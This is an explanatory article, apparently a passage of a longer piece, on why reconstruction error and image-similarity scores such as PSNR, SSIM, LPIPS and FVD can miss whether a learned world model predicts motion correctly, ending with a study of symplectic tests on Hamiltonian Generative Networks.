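# Why reconstruction error and image-similarity scores can miss whether a learned world model captures dynamics

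## What a learned world model is and what image scores measure

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given the actions a person, robot or program takes in it. Robots use these predictions to compare possible movements before making one, and engineers train controllers inside a model when trials on the real machine would be slow or dangerous. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea, older than the name, to the "forward models" of motor-control research, which estimate the sensory and physical consequences of a motor command.

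Many world models learn from camera images and can also generate the images they predict. A simple way to test such a model is to compute an image score, which is any number that measures how similar the predicted images are to the real ones. But people who use a world model mostly need it to be right about motion, including where things go, how fast they move, and what an action does to them.

### A pendulum in front of a camera

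Take a pendulum with a small motor at its pivot. Its angle θ and its angular velocity ω, together with the torque a from the motor, determine what happens next. Over a short time step Δt, to a good approximation,

ω_next = ω + Δt · (−k sin θ + c · a)

θ_next = θ + Δt · ω_next

where k stands for the pull of gravity and c for the strength of the motor. The pair (θ, ω) is the physical state s, and the two lines together are an instance of a general rule, s_next = f(s, a). A camera turns the state into an image, x = g(s).

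A single image does not show velocity. In a sharp photograph, a pendulum swinging left through its lowest point looks the same as one swinging right, although a moment later they will be on opposite sides. Two frames a known time apart reveal the velocity. For this reason, *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026), which uses a pendulum as one of its test systems, defines the encoder as a function of the whole history of images and actions.

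A world model starts without f, g or s. It learns from recorded images and actions, and in its classic form it has three parts:

- The encoder h turns the history into a latent state, the model's internal numerical summary of what it has observed: z = h(images so far, earlier actions).
- The dynamics model f̂ predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action: ẑ_next = f̂(z, a).
- The decoder d turns a latent state back into an image: x̂ = d(z).

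Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues built PlaNet to control simulated robots (*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, 2018). It has all three parts, plus one that predicts rewards. Its decoder supplies a training signal but isn't used to choose actions. Other designs drop the decoder. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a model with only an encoder and a predictor of future latent states, so it has no image score unless someone adds a decoder afterwards. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (2024) describes the other extreme, GameNGen, a neural copy of the video game DOOM that generates each frame from the preceding frames and actions.

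### Scores that compare two pictures

The simplest image score is the mean squared error (MSE). For a real frame x and a drawn frame x̂ with N pixel values each,

MSE = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, where higher is better:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(L² / MSE)

Here L is the largest possible pixel value, which is 255 in ordinary 8-bit images. GameNGen's next-frame PSNR of 29.4 corresponds to a typical error of about 9 brightness levels out of 255.

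Engineers like both measures because they are easy to compute and to optimise, but they match perceived quality badly. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, demonstrated this with a photograph of a boat, which they altered in several ways while holding the MSE at 210. A slightly brighter copy looked almost perfect. A blurred copy with the same MSE looked poor. Their alternative, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small windows of the two images by average brightness μ, variance σ² and covariance σ_xy (y is the second image):

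SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

The constants C₁ = (0.01L)² and C₂ = (0.03L)² keep the fraction stable in flat or dark regions. An 11-by-11-pixel window moves across the image, and the final score is the average over all positions. Identical images score 1. The brighter boat scored 0.99 and the blurred one 0.71. The index's inventors designed it to predict how people rate image quality and checked it against ratings of 344 compressed photographs.

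Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) has the same purpose and borrows a neural network to serve it. Both images pass through a network with existing training in a visual task such as classification. At each layer l the method normalises the network's internal activations φ, takes their squared difference with a learned weight w for each channel, averages over positions and adds up the layers:

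LPIPS = Σ_l average over positions of ‖w_l ⊙ (φ_l(x) − φ_l(x̂))‖²

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 human judgments, most of them about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. They also measured the distance between patches using features from classification networks, where a lower distance means greater similarity. Before any tuning of the weights, these distances matched human judgments 67 to 69 percent of the time, against about 63 percent for pixel distance and for SSIM. People scored 73.9 percent by the same measure, so the networks were not far below human performance.

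### Scores that compare collections

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does not pair a drawn image with a real one. It comes from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), a work on networks that generate images from random input, where no "correct" image exists to compare with. The procedure runs many real and many generated images through an image-classification network called Inception, and summarises each collection of activations by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. It then computes the distance between two Gaussian distributions with those values:

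FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^(1/2))

FID processes the frames of a video separately, so shuffling them doesn't change the score. *GeoSCope* (2026), a paper on driving models, therefore describes FID as unable to detect flicker.

The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) applies the same formula to whole clips. In *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018) replaced Inception with I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions in YouTube videos, so that the activations would reflect change over time as well as appearance. They designed the score to cover visual quality, temporal coherence and diversity, and found that it agreed well with human judgments of generated videos. The score rose when they swapped frames or spliced videos together, but *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024) later reported that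 it rises only slightly under large temporal corruption. FVD also depends on the number of videos. Even two random halves of the same real data set have a distance above zero, so models need to be compared on equal numbers of videos.

### Four measurements that share a name

An image score is incomplete without a description of how the model generated the image. Papers use "reconstruction quality" and "prediction quality" loosely for four procedures that test different parts of a model.

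In redrawing, the encoder receives the same frame that the decoder has to draw. The reconstruction term in PlaNet's training objective measures this task. Hafner and colleagues assume Gaussian pixel noise of fixed size, so maximising that term is equivalent to minimising MSE. Deleting f̂ from the pendulum model above would not change its redrawing error.

One-step prediction does use the dynamics model. The encoder receives real frames up to now, f̂ advances the latent state once, and the decoder draws the next frame before the encoder receives it. The next prediction then starts from the real frame, so errors don't build up. Researchers call this teacher forcing. *WorldOcc* (2026), a paper on predicting the occupied space around a car, scores an earlier model, I²-World, this way. The overlap between predicted and real occupancy stays between 56.6 and 58.3 percent across the reported horizons.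 *WorldOcc* describes these numbers as "reconstruction-level fidelity given perfect per-step context, not a multi-step forecast", although their stability can look like evidence of accurate long-range prediction.

In an open-loop rollout, the model is given a starting history and a sequence of actions, then predicts many steps using its own outputs in place of the real frames. The score compares each predicted frame with the real frame recorded under the same actions. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports such rollouts for videos of a robot arm pushing objects. For a model trained with teacher forcing, SSIM fell from 0.794 on frames within the training horizon to 0.712 on frames beyond it, and LPIPS rose from 0.055 to 0.106.

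A model with perfect one-step predictions would also make perfect long ones, as Hafner and colleagues point out, but when capacity is limited, the best one-step model is generally not the best at many steps. Rollout error can grow even when the dynamics model is accurate. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) describes a process that multiplies a number by 0.9 and adds new random noise at every step. The fitted model learned a factor of 0.9001, but its squared error at sixteen steps was still five times its one-step error, because the noise accumulates however accurate the model is. The ideal pendulum has no such noise, so a rising error there does point to a fault in the model or in its estimate of the starting state.

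FVD compares sets of videos, so it does not measure whether each prediction matches its own outcome. Suppose a model predicts the futures of a hundred pendulum episodes, and the predictions are then shuffled at random among the episodes. Each prediction is now paired with the wrong torques and the wrong starting swing, but the set of predictions is the same, so the FVD does not change. PSNR and SSIM would change, because they compare each prediction with a specific sequence. Unterthiner and colleagues note that including the starting frames in each clip restores part of the link between a prediction and its episode. *WorldPack* (2025) reports that the public code of one navigation benchmark computes FVD separately for each real and generated pair and averages the results, although FVD is defined as a distance between sets.

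### What it takes to have the dynamics right

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider give an exact definition of a faithful model, for environments without randomness. Once the encoder has received enough history, two conditions must hold:

- State sufficiency: if two moments have the same latent state, they have the same physical state. In symbols, z = z′ implies s = s′.
- Dynamics equivariance: encoding the real next observation gives the same result as predicting it in latent space, f̂(z, a) = z_next.

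Sufficiency and equivariance each rule out a failure that the other permits. An encoder that outputs zero for every image satisfies equivariance because the next latent state is trivial to predict, but its output contains no information about the pendulum. An encoder that perfectly recovers θ and ω satisfies sufficiency, even if f̂ predicts that the pendulum will swing the wrong way.

Neither condition involves pixels or a decoder, except that images are the encoder's input. The latent state must determine the angle and the velocity, but it may omit the grain of the wall behind the pendulum if the wall never changes, and it may store the angle in any coordinates as long as f̂ updates them correctly. A faithful model could therefore have a bad decoder and produce poor images. Testing these conditions requires other tools, such as a probe, which is a small separate model that reads physical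 quantities from the latent state, and latent rollout consistency, a score that compares predicted latent states with encoded ones.

The standard is strict because it requires the complete physical state, whatever the task. Wang, Wang and colleagues take the more practical view that a world model is useful when it predicts the aspects of the future that a planner or policy can exploit. On that view, a model may be good enough for a task without being faithful.

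### How a planner uses the model

A planner tries candidate action sequences in the model and carries out the one that scores best. The models discussed here are most commonly used with model-predictive control, in which the planner looks several steps ahead, executes only the first action, takes in the new observation, and plans again. Replanning after each action limits the damage from errors late in a rollout.

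The cross-entropy method searches for a high-reward action sequence. PlaNet's version starts with a broad Gaussian distribution over action sequences and samples many of them. It rolls each one out in latent space and adds up the predicted rewards, without generating any images. It then keeps the best few sequences, fits a new Gaussian to them, and samples again. After a fixed number of rounds, the planner takes the first action of the final Gaussian's mean sequence.

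Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the method to swing a pendulum upright with the latent dynamics of TD-MPC2, a control system whose model has no decoder. At every control step, the search ran 30 rounds of 300 sequences and kept the best 30 from each round, so it evaluated 9,000 predicted trajectories to choose one torque. A probe converted each predicted latent state into angle and velocity. The search then scored each sequence by its weighted squared distance from the upright, motionless state, summed over the horizon, with lower scores being better. The choice of torque therefore depends on how thousands of sequences rank under f̂'s predictions, and most of those sequences are never carried out.

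### What an image score alone supports

Suppose a paper on a pendulum model reports only a PSNR of 30. If the model was redrawing frames its encoder had received, a reader can conclude that the latent state holds enough information to draw the scene about that well, but can conclude nothing about f̂. If the model was predicting one step ahead, the score does depend on f̂, but only over a fraction of a second. The score is most informative if it comes from an open-loop rollout of several seconds. It then shows that the predicted frames stayed close to the real ones for the starting positions and torques tested, and a badly wrong velocity would by then have put the rod in the wrong place. How much that error would have lowered the PSNR depends on how many pixels the rod covers.

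Even the rollout covers only the actions in the recording, but a planner needs predictions for alternative actions. *Kepler4D* (2026), which generates driving videos with altered motions, notes that its PSNR and SSIM scores compare images with the recorded reference and do not establish whether an alternative motion is correct. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (Fan, Chi and colleagues, 2026) also found that standard video-quality scores correlate poorly with human judgments of generated robot videos.

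Some current papers report other measurements alongside image scores. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, FID and FVD for 500 robot trajectories. It also tracks the target object in the generated and real videos and reports the distance between the two positions. Finally, it checks whether ranking the action sequences by their generated videos places the 284 that succeeded above the 216 that failed.

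## How a good image score can hide wrong motion

Suppose a world model has to predict a black frame of 64 by 64 pixels with a white ball of 4 by 4 pixels on it. Intensities run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the ball covers 16 of the 4,096 pixels, or 0.4 percent of the frame. An engineer then compares the prediction with the real frame.

### Small objects on large backgrounds

If the predicted ball is in the wrong place and does not overlap the real one, 32 pixels are wrong: 16 are black that should be white, and 16 are white that should be black. Each has a squared error of 1, so the MSE is 32/4096. If the model leaves the ball out, only 16 pixels are wrong. Suppose instead that the predicted ball is in the right place, but the whole frame is 0.1 too bright. The ball is already white, so the error comes from the 4,080 background pixels, which each have a squared error of 0.01.

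| Predicted frame | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Ball missing | 0.0039 | 24.1 dB |
| Ball in the wrong place | 0.0078 | 21.1 dB |
| Ball in the right place, frame 0.1 too bright | 0.0100 | 20.0 dB |

The brightened frame, the only prediction with the ball in the right place, ranks last. SSIM gives the same order with wider gaps. An 11-by-11 window has 2,916 possible positions inside the frame, and only 196 of them touch a ball that is well away from the edges. If the ball is missing, all the other windows match perfectly, so SSIM cannot fall below 0.93. If the ball is far from its true place, SSIM cannot fall below 0.87. The brightened frame scores less than 0.08 because in black regions SSIM compares a brightness of 0 with one of 0.1, which gives C₁/(0.1² + C₁), or about 0.01.

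The same thing happens with real video. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, trained networks to predict the next frame from the previous four and tested them on clips of human actions in which most of the image stands still. On full frames, copying the last input frame, which predicts no motion, gave a PSNR of 30.0 dB, higher than the 29.6 dB of their best model. On the moving areas alone, the model scored 32.0 dB and the copy 28.6 dB.

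The imbalance also affects training, because many world models learn by reducing reconstruction error. *Dreaming* (2020) describes a failure called "object vanishing", in which small objects contribute so little error that the encoder barely learns to represent them. *MuDreamer* (2024) reports the same failure for the ball in Cup Catch, a task where planning requires knowing the ball's position.

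Size is only part of the explanation. In *Drama* (2024), a small model's predicted frames of the video game Breakout often lacked the ball, while a larger version kept it in most frames. The small version also kept the ball in Pong, which has a similar paddle and ball but no coloured bricks, so the bricks seem to have used up capacity needed to represent the ball. In *IntPhys 2* (2025), a test of physical understanding, the video model Cosmos failed to reproduce a ball even when redrawing frames in which it was visible. The researchers suspected that its small size was the cause but called this speculative.

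### Errors that stop growing with distance

If the predicted ball is d whole pixels to one side of the real one, the MSE is 8d/4096 as long as the two overlap. One pixel of error gives 27.1 dB, two pixels 24.1 dB and three pixels 22.3 dB. At four pixels or more, the balls no longer overlap, and the score stays at 21.1 dB however far apart they are.

Suppose the real ball has moved 20 pixels to the right. One model predicts 16 pixels to the right, a 20 percent error in speed, and another predicts 20 pixels to the left. Both predictions score 21.1 dB, although a planner could probably work with the first model and the second would badly mislead it. A frame with no ball scores as well as one with the ball two pixels off, and better than one with the ball any further off. With a textured background, the exact scores depend on what lies behind the ball, but they still don't depend in any regular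 way on how far off the ball is.

MSE has this property because it treats each pixel separately and ignores where the errors are. *Proximally Sensitive Error for Anomaly Detection and Feature Learning* (2022) proposes using Gaussian smoothing to give more weight to clustered errors, since objects occupy neighbouring pixels and noise is scattered. This would help distinguish a missing ball from faint noise. But once a misplaced ball is farther from its true position than the width of the Gaussian, it produces two error clusters whose size no longer depends on the distance, so the score would still level off, though at a slightly larger distance than MSE does.

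### When several futures are possible

Suppose the ball is about to go left or right with equal probability, and nothing in the earlier frames shows which. A model that commits to one side has no error half the time and an MSE of 0.0078 the other half, for an average of 0.0039. A model that draws a half-bright ball on each side has 32 pixels that are off by 0.5 whichever way the ball goes, so its MSE is 32 × 0.25 / 4096, or 0.0020. The second model has half the average error, even though it predicts two faint balls, which never happens.

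The factor of two is general. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of all possible frames. If X is the real frame and X′ is a future drawn independently with exactly the right probabilities, then

E‖X − X′‖² = 2 · E‖X − E[X]‖²

A perfect simulator of a random environment shows one possible outcome, so its mean squared error is, on average, twice that of the blurry average of all possible outcomes. Doubling the error lowers PSNR by 3 dB, so the perfect simulator would score 3 dB worse than the blur. If an object is equally likely to appear in any of ten positions that don't overlap, even an empty frame has a lower error (0.0039) than a frame that shows the object in one of those positions (0.0070 on average).

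Mathieu and colleagues used this argument in 2015 to explain why predicted video was often blurry. If a pixel has two equally likely values, their average minimises the squared error even when that average almost never occurs. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median instead of the mean, but this doesn't bring back the ball. With three or more possible positions, each pixel is black most of the time, so the frame with the lowest expected absolute error has no ball in it. One of their remedies was adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish real continuations from generated ones and can easily detect an average of two futures.

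The models they trained on squared error had the worst PSNR in the test, at most 27.6 dB in moving areas, even though PSNR is itself a measure of squared error. This complicates the argument somewhat. The theory describes the best possible prediction under a given score, and a real network's prediction may be far from that.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Flows Forget*, used only open-loop rollouts to test a model that predicts 64 frames of a robot handling objects from a starting frame and an image of the goal. On the five hardest demonstrations, the group of variants that reached the lowest absolute pixel error also produced the least motion. Their total frame-to-frame change was 19 to 31 units, compared with 41 to 64 for the researchers' main method. Pixel errors were nearly the same, at 13.5 to 13.9 for the group and 13.7 to 13.9 for the main method. An engineer who chose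 by pixel error would therefore have gained almost no pixel accuracy and lost about half the motion.

A linear blend of the starting frame and the goal frame scored even higher. It makes the moving object look semi-transparent and never shows the robot grasping it, but its PSNR on 650 demonstrations was 22.0 dB, compared with at most 19.8 dB for the model.

Low pixel error doesn't always come with little motion, though. In a test on 100 demonstrations, Chen and colleagues compared two pairs of training runs, where one run in each pair had additional losses on the decoded frames. These losses lowered the pixel error in both pairs, but total motion rose from 26 to 69 units in one pair and fell from 58 to 47 in the other. The drop in pixel error therefore didn't show whether motion had increased or decreased.

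### Velocity that a single frame does not contain

A still image of a pendulum shows its angle θ but not its angular velocity ω, so a decoder needs only θ to reconstruct a single frame. The encoder may receive a long history from which ω would be easy to compute, but the frame can be reconstructed perfectly without ω, so the reconstruction error does not train the encoder to keep it. A model that discards ω fails the condition of state sufficiency, because two physical states with the same angle and opposite velocities share one latent state.

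The error appears when the dynamics model predicts from that latent state. Suppose the pendulum passes its lowest point at 2 radians per second, sometimes moving left and sometimes right. A tenth of a second later, it is about 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees, to one side. The dynamics model f̂ receives the same latent state and torque in both cases, so it makes the same prediction. If both directions are equally common in the data, predicting a pendulum still at its lowest point minimizes the squared error in the angle, while predicting two faint rods minimizes the squared error in the pixels. The ideal pendulum has no randomness, so all of the blur here comes from information the encoder discarded.

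Training on prediction gives a model a reason to store velocity, since the next frame depends on it. Mathieu and colleagues made this distinction between reconstructing images and predicting them. Having the model reconstruct two consecutive frames from one latent state also helps. Good predicted frames still don't prove that a model has captured the motion, because it could in principle store the elapsed time instead and use it to recall memorised frames. *SyMetric* (Higgins, Jaegle and colleagues, 2021) describes this case.

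### Velocity errors that need time to show

A model that does store velocity can store it slightly wrong. Suppose the real ball drifts to the right at 0.2 pixels per frame, and the model has learned 0.18, so its ball is 10 percent too slow. Pixels that the ball covers partly appear grey. The predicted ball then falls behind by 0.02 pixels per frame:

| Frame | Real position | Predicted position | PSNR |
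|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.8 | 41.1 dB |
| 50 | 10 | 9 | 27.1 dB |
| 100 | 20 | 18 | 24.1 dB |
| 200 | 40 | 36 | 21.1 dB |

If the training and test sequences are both ten frames long, PSNR never falls below 41 dB. Brightening the whole frame by 0.01, which few people would notice, would lower PSNR more than this error in speed does.

The length of the test sequence can change which model has the lower image error. Higgins and colleagues compared the Hamiltonian Generative Network, a model that learns the motion of energy-conserving systems from images, with their own revised version of it on 13 data sets. Both models trained on sequences of 60 steps. On test sequences of four interacting particles, the original had less than half the revised model's image error over the first 60 steps, but nearly eight times its error over the next 60. The original had the lower error over the first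 60 steps on six of the data sets, and on five of those six it had the higher error over the next 60.

### What LPIPS and FVD repair

LPIPS usually penalizes a blurred prediction more than MSE does, because it compares features that respond to edges and textures. This only partly fixes the averaging problem. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the ghostly blend of two frames beat the model on both PSNR and LPIPS, with an LPIPS of 0.159 against the model's best of 0.190 (lower is better).

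LPIPS also averages over all positions in the frame, so an error in a small object still contributes little to the score. Like PSNR and SSIM, it scores each frame independently, as Allen, Doersch and colleagues point out in *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (2025). It therefore does not measure whether successive frames fit together.

FVD doesn't require a match with the one future that occurred. A model that sends the ball left in half of its clips and right in the other half can have an FVD near zero, so a blur has no advantage. Unterthiner and colleagues asked people to compare videos from models that had tied on one measure. FVD could still separate models that had tied on another measure, in line with the human judgments, but no other measure could reliably do this for models that had tied on FVD.

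But FVD does not compare each prediction with its own outcome. If an action decides which way the ball goes, a model could ignore the action, still predict that half of the balls go each way, and have the same FVD. In their survey of robotic manipulation, Wang and colleagues warn that a model that generates plausible video can fail as a world model if its predictions are not aligned with the robot's actions.

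FVD can also disagree with scores that compare matching frames. *Ctrl-V* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compares driving videos generated with and without the positions of surrounding objects. On one data set of simulated driving, the model given the objects' positions in the first three frames and the last one had better PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, but the model without them had better FVD, 331 against 341. The FVD gap is small and comes from only 200 videos, and on three other data sets all four scores agreed.

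Another weakness of FVD is that it depends more on the content of individual frames than on motion. In its main experiment, *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* distorted real videos in two ways. One version applied the same distortion to every frame of a clip, while the other varied the distortion from frame to frame, so the picture wobbled. The individual frames were about equally bad in both versions, with FID scores at most about 1 percent apart. FVD was 3.6 to 35.7 percent higher for the wobbling version, depending on the data set.

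They then removed motion altogether by repeating the first frame of each generated video 16 times, and selected 2,048 of the 16,384 still videos to make FVD as low as possible. For one generator of time-lapse sky videos, the selected still videos scored 116, better than the 157 for its moving videos. For a second generator on the same data set, the still and moving videos scored about the same. In the other eight combinations of generator and data set, the still videos scored worse, so FVD is somewhat sensitive to motion.

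The researchers attribute the bias to how I3D, the action-recognition network behind FVD, was trained. An action-recognition network can often identify an action without using motion. For example, a saxophone in the picture is enough to identify "playing saxophone". Features from VideoMAE-v2, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of videos, were less biased. Selecting still videos lowered FVD by at most 13 percent with VideoMAE-v2 features, compared with 32 to 55 percent with I3D features.

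Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, confirmed this by splitting the distance into separate directions in feature space. They looked at real videos with a blur that changed from frame to frame. With I3D, the ten main directions for appearance carried 66 percent of the distance from the originals, and the ten main directions for flicker carried 27 percent. With VideoMAE, the shares were 18 and 61 percent. (The two groups of directions overlap, so these shares are not exclusive.)

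Even the better features can miss wrong motion in a single video. Allen and colleagues ranked 2,364 predicted videos by their distance from the real continuation. One video with clearly wrong motion ranked among the closest matches with both I3D features (38th) and VideoMAE features (74th). With features computed from the tracks of moving points, it ranked 1,655th.

*Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) found that FVD is sensitive to motion over short segments but "essentially blind" to content that repeats unrealistically over time.

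### Masks, motion weights and longer rollouts

Two possible remedies for these faults are to score only the moving parts of the frame and to run the model for longer. The first largely fixes background dominance. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026), for example, computes PSNR and SSIM only inside a mask that covers the robot arm and the object it handles. With a mask like this, a brighter background no longer outweighs a missing ball.

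A mask based only on the real video can give almost no weight to motion that appears only in the prediction. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) weights each pixel's squared error by 0.01 plus the largest change at that pixel in the real video. Suppose the real ball jumps from one place to another in a two-frame clip. In the second frame, leaving the ball out produces 28 times as much error as making the frame 0.1 too bright, so the prediction that is too bright but physically right ranks first. But drawing the ball in a third place, where nothing moved in the real video, produces only 1 percent more error than leaving it out. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) avoids this by scoring every region that moved in either the real video or the generated one, so motion in the wrong place counts fully.

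Some masks exclude moving pixels instead of selecting them. *Momentum* (2026), a paper on video world models, restricts PSNR and LPIPS to pixels that are static in both videos. Its "mPSNR" therefore measures how well the background is preserved, not how accurate the motion is.

LPIPS is harder to mask than PSNR because its features mix neighbouring pixels. *Momentum* works around this by pasting the real moving regions into the generated frame before comparing the frames. *WildRayZer* (2026) instead masks the map of feature differences that LPIPS can produce, and notes that different implementations give different results.

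Someone also has to decide what belongs in the mask. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) trains world models to redraw only the parts of an image that matter for a task, and lists the need for correct prior knowledge as a limitation. In one task, a segmentation network given a single example to learn from could not outline the small target objects well enough, and small objects are where a mask is most useful.

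Even a perfect mask doesn't fix saturation or averaging, because in both cases all of the error lies inside the mask. A ball that is 4 pixels off still scores the same as one that is 40 pixels off, and two half-bright balls still have half the error of a single full-brightness ball at a guessed position. Adding a term for the amount of motion to the training loss may not help either. Chen and colleagues tried two versions, and in one, total motion fell to a third of its previous level.

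Longer rollouts help by giving small velocity errors time to become visible and by exposing models that never stored velocity at all. However, if the future is uncertain, the number of possible outcomes grows with time, and so does the scoring advantage of a blurry prediction. PSNR can also saturate. At frame 50 of the constant-speed example, a ball that is 10 percent too slow scores 27.1 dB and one that never moved scores 21.1 dB. At frame 200, both score 21.1 dB.

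## Testing a model of an energy-conserving system learned from images

In 2021, Higgins and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested directly whether models trained on images had learned the right dynamics. They chose systems that conserve energy because physics gives an exact criterion for whether two descriptions of such a system's motion are equivalent. They trained 119 models and compared the results of this test with the usual image errors.

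### Motion derived from energy

Hamiltonian mechanics is a reformulation of Newton's laws that describes a system by its positions q and momenta p. (In the simplest cases, momentum is mass times velocity.) The pair (q, p) is the physical state, and the set of all possible pairs is the phase space. A single function, the Hamiltonian H(q, p), gives the total energy and also determines the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

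dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Energy stays constant under these equations, because the two contributions to its rate of change cancel:

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

The simplest system in the study is a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with H = kq²/2 + p²/(2m). The basic version of the data uses k = 2 and m = 0.5, so H = q² + p², dq/dt = 2p and dp/dt = −2q. The state therefore moves around a circle in phase space, and a larger circle means more energy. One full turn takes π seconds, or about 63 video frames.

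The Hamiltonian Generative Network (HGN), the type of model in the study, applies the same equations to its latent state. Its encoder turns a sequence of frames into abstract positions Q and momenta P. A neural network assigns an energy to each latent state, and the derivatives of that energy move the state forward in small time steps. The decoder draws each frame from Q alone. This design ensures that the latent state follows some Hamiltonian, but not necessarily the right one.

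### Two descriptions of one motion

The distance between the latent state and the true state is an unreliable test of the model, because the same motion has many equally correct descriptions. For the mass on a spring, we can replace position q and momentum p with the angle around the circle and a number that depends only on the circle's size. The angle changes at a constant rate and the other number never changes. Neither resembles q or p, but Hamilton's equations hold in both descriptions. Physicists call a change of coordinates that preserves the form of these equations a canonical transformation.

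Nothing in training favors the coordinates a physicist would choose. The latent state is also usually larger than the true one. The study's improved model, HGN++, uses 32 numbers, while the mass on a spring needs only two.

Higgins and colleagues therefore tested whether a canonical transformation connects some part of the latent space to the true phase space. They began by fitting a map F from latent states S = (Q, P) to true states s = (q, p), using trajectories with known true states. They then measured how much of the variation in the true state the map recovers:

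R² = 1 − Σ‖F(S) − s‖² / Σ‖s − s̄‖²

Here s̄ is the average true state. An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the map does no better than always predicting s̄.

The remaining step checks the geometry of the map through its Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives that shows how each true coordinate changes with each latent one. Let A be the matrix [0, I; −I, 0], which pairs every position with its momentum. A map is symplectic if J A Jᵀ = A at every point, where the A on the left has the size of the latent state and the A on the right has the size of the true state. Canonical transformations have this property. The score for it is

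Sym = MSE(c · ÂÂᵀ, I), where Â = J A Jᵀ

A perfect map scores 0. The constant c allows for a model whose energy is in different units, and multiplying Â by its transpose allows for a model that has learned the energy with its sign reversed.

When the true system has only one position and one momentum, the calculation reduces to a single number at each point:

a = Σᵢ (∂q/∂Qᵢ · ∂p/∂Pᵢ − ∂q/∂Pᵢ · ∂p/∂Qᵢ)

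If the latent state also has just one pair, a is the factor by which F scales small areas of phase space, and Sym measures whether that factor is the same everywhere. A map that doubles both coordinates passes because it multiplies every area by 4. The map q = Q, p = P³ recovers the true state exactly and has an R² of 1, but it fails because its area factor, 3P², varies with P.

A model passes the full test, called SyMetric, if R² is above 0.9 and Sym is below 0.05. These thresholds are practical choices that worked well in the study and are not derived from physics.

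### A clock in place of dynamics

Higgins and colleagues explain the need for Sym with a hypothetical model that predicts frames without learning the system's dynamics. Its latent positions are the starting position, the starting velocity and the elapsed time t. Its latent momenta are all zero, and its energy function is the momentum paired with t. Under Hamilton's equations, t then increases at a constant rate and nothing else changes. A sufficiently powerful decoder could memorise which frame belongs to each combination of starting conditions and time, so every predicted frame would be perfect.

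R² could also be perfect, because a flexible map F can learn the formula for the true position of the mass on a spring at time t, q₀ cos 2t + p₀ sin 2t, where q₀ and p₀ are the starting position and momentum. But the latent momenta never vary, so nothing in the fit makes the map depend on them. Every term in a contains a derivative with respect to a latent momentum, so a is zero everywhere, and no choice of c can rescale it to 1.

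This model's dynamics only count steps. They would work equally well for a pendulum or a pair of planets, because all the physics is in the decoder. A decoder trained on 60 steps would receive unfamiliar values of t from step 61 onwards, so a longer rollout would probably expose the flaw. The example shows what is possible in principle, but the study does not report a trained model that behaved this way.

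### The experiment

The data came from a companion paper by an overlapping team, *Which priors matter?* (Botev, Jaegle and colleagues, 2021), which published 17 simulated data sets with the true state for every frame. Higgins and colleagues used 13 of them, with images of 32 by 32 pixels. They include springs, single and double pendulums, two bodies orbiting each other, groups of 4 and 16 interacting particles, and a camera circling a room. Two more show players' strategies changing in simple games. These strategies follow similar cycles, although nothing physical moves. Harder versions of the spring, pendulum and orbit data, marked "+c", also vary the colours, the placement of the objects and physical constants such as mass.

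The researchers developed HGN++ by trying many settings and design changes to HGN. They first compared the variants on the basic spring data and used the new measures to help choose among them. Good results on that data set are therefore partly due to this selection.

The "reconstruction error" is the image error on test data over the first 60 steps, which is the length of the training rollouts. The "extrapolation error" covers the 60 steps after that. For HGN++, even the reconstruction error measures prediction, because the encoder receives 5 frames and the model then predicts the next 60. The original HGN was trained to reconstruct 30 frames that its encoder had already received.

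Both errors divide the squared pixel difference by the summed squared brightness of the real frame, which stops a large black background from diluting the error. Even so, Botev and colleagues warn that on the spring data, a model that always draws a black frame could have a lower error than one that has the correct dynamics but misplaces the object because its timing is off by a fixed amount.

The researchers judged these measures against an independent indicator of model quality, valid prediction time (VPT), which is the number of steps before the image error first exceeds 0.025 in a rollout of 256 to 1,000 steps. A model with the right dynamics should stay accurate far beyond its training length, at least if the system is not chaotic. Since energy-conserving motion is reversible, the researchers ran the models both forward and backward in time and averaged the two results.

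They then took the top 20 percent of models by VPT and calculated how closely each measure's ranking of them matched the VPT ranking. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The table leaves out the correlations' signs because lower is better for the errors and Sym. R² and Sym have two values because they fitted F twice, once with a small neural network and once with polynomials.

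| Measure | Rank correlation with VPT |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, steps 1–60 | 0.07 |
| Extrapolation error, steps 61–120 | 0.33 |
| R² | 0.59 (network), 0.41 (polynomial) |
| Sym | 0.37 (network), 0.45 (polynomial) |

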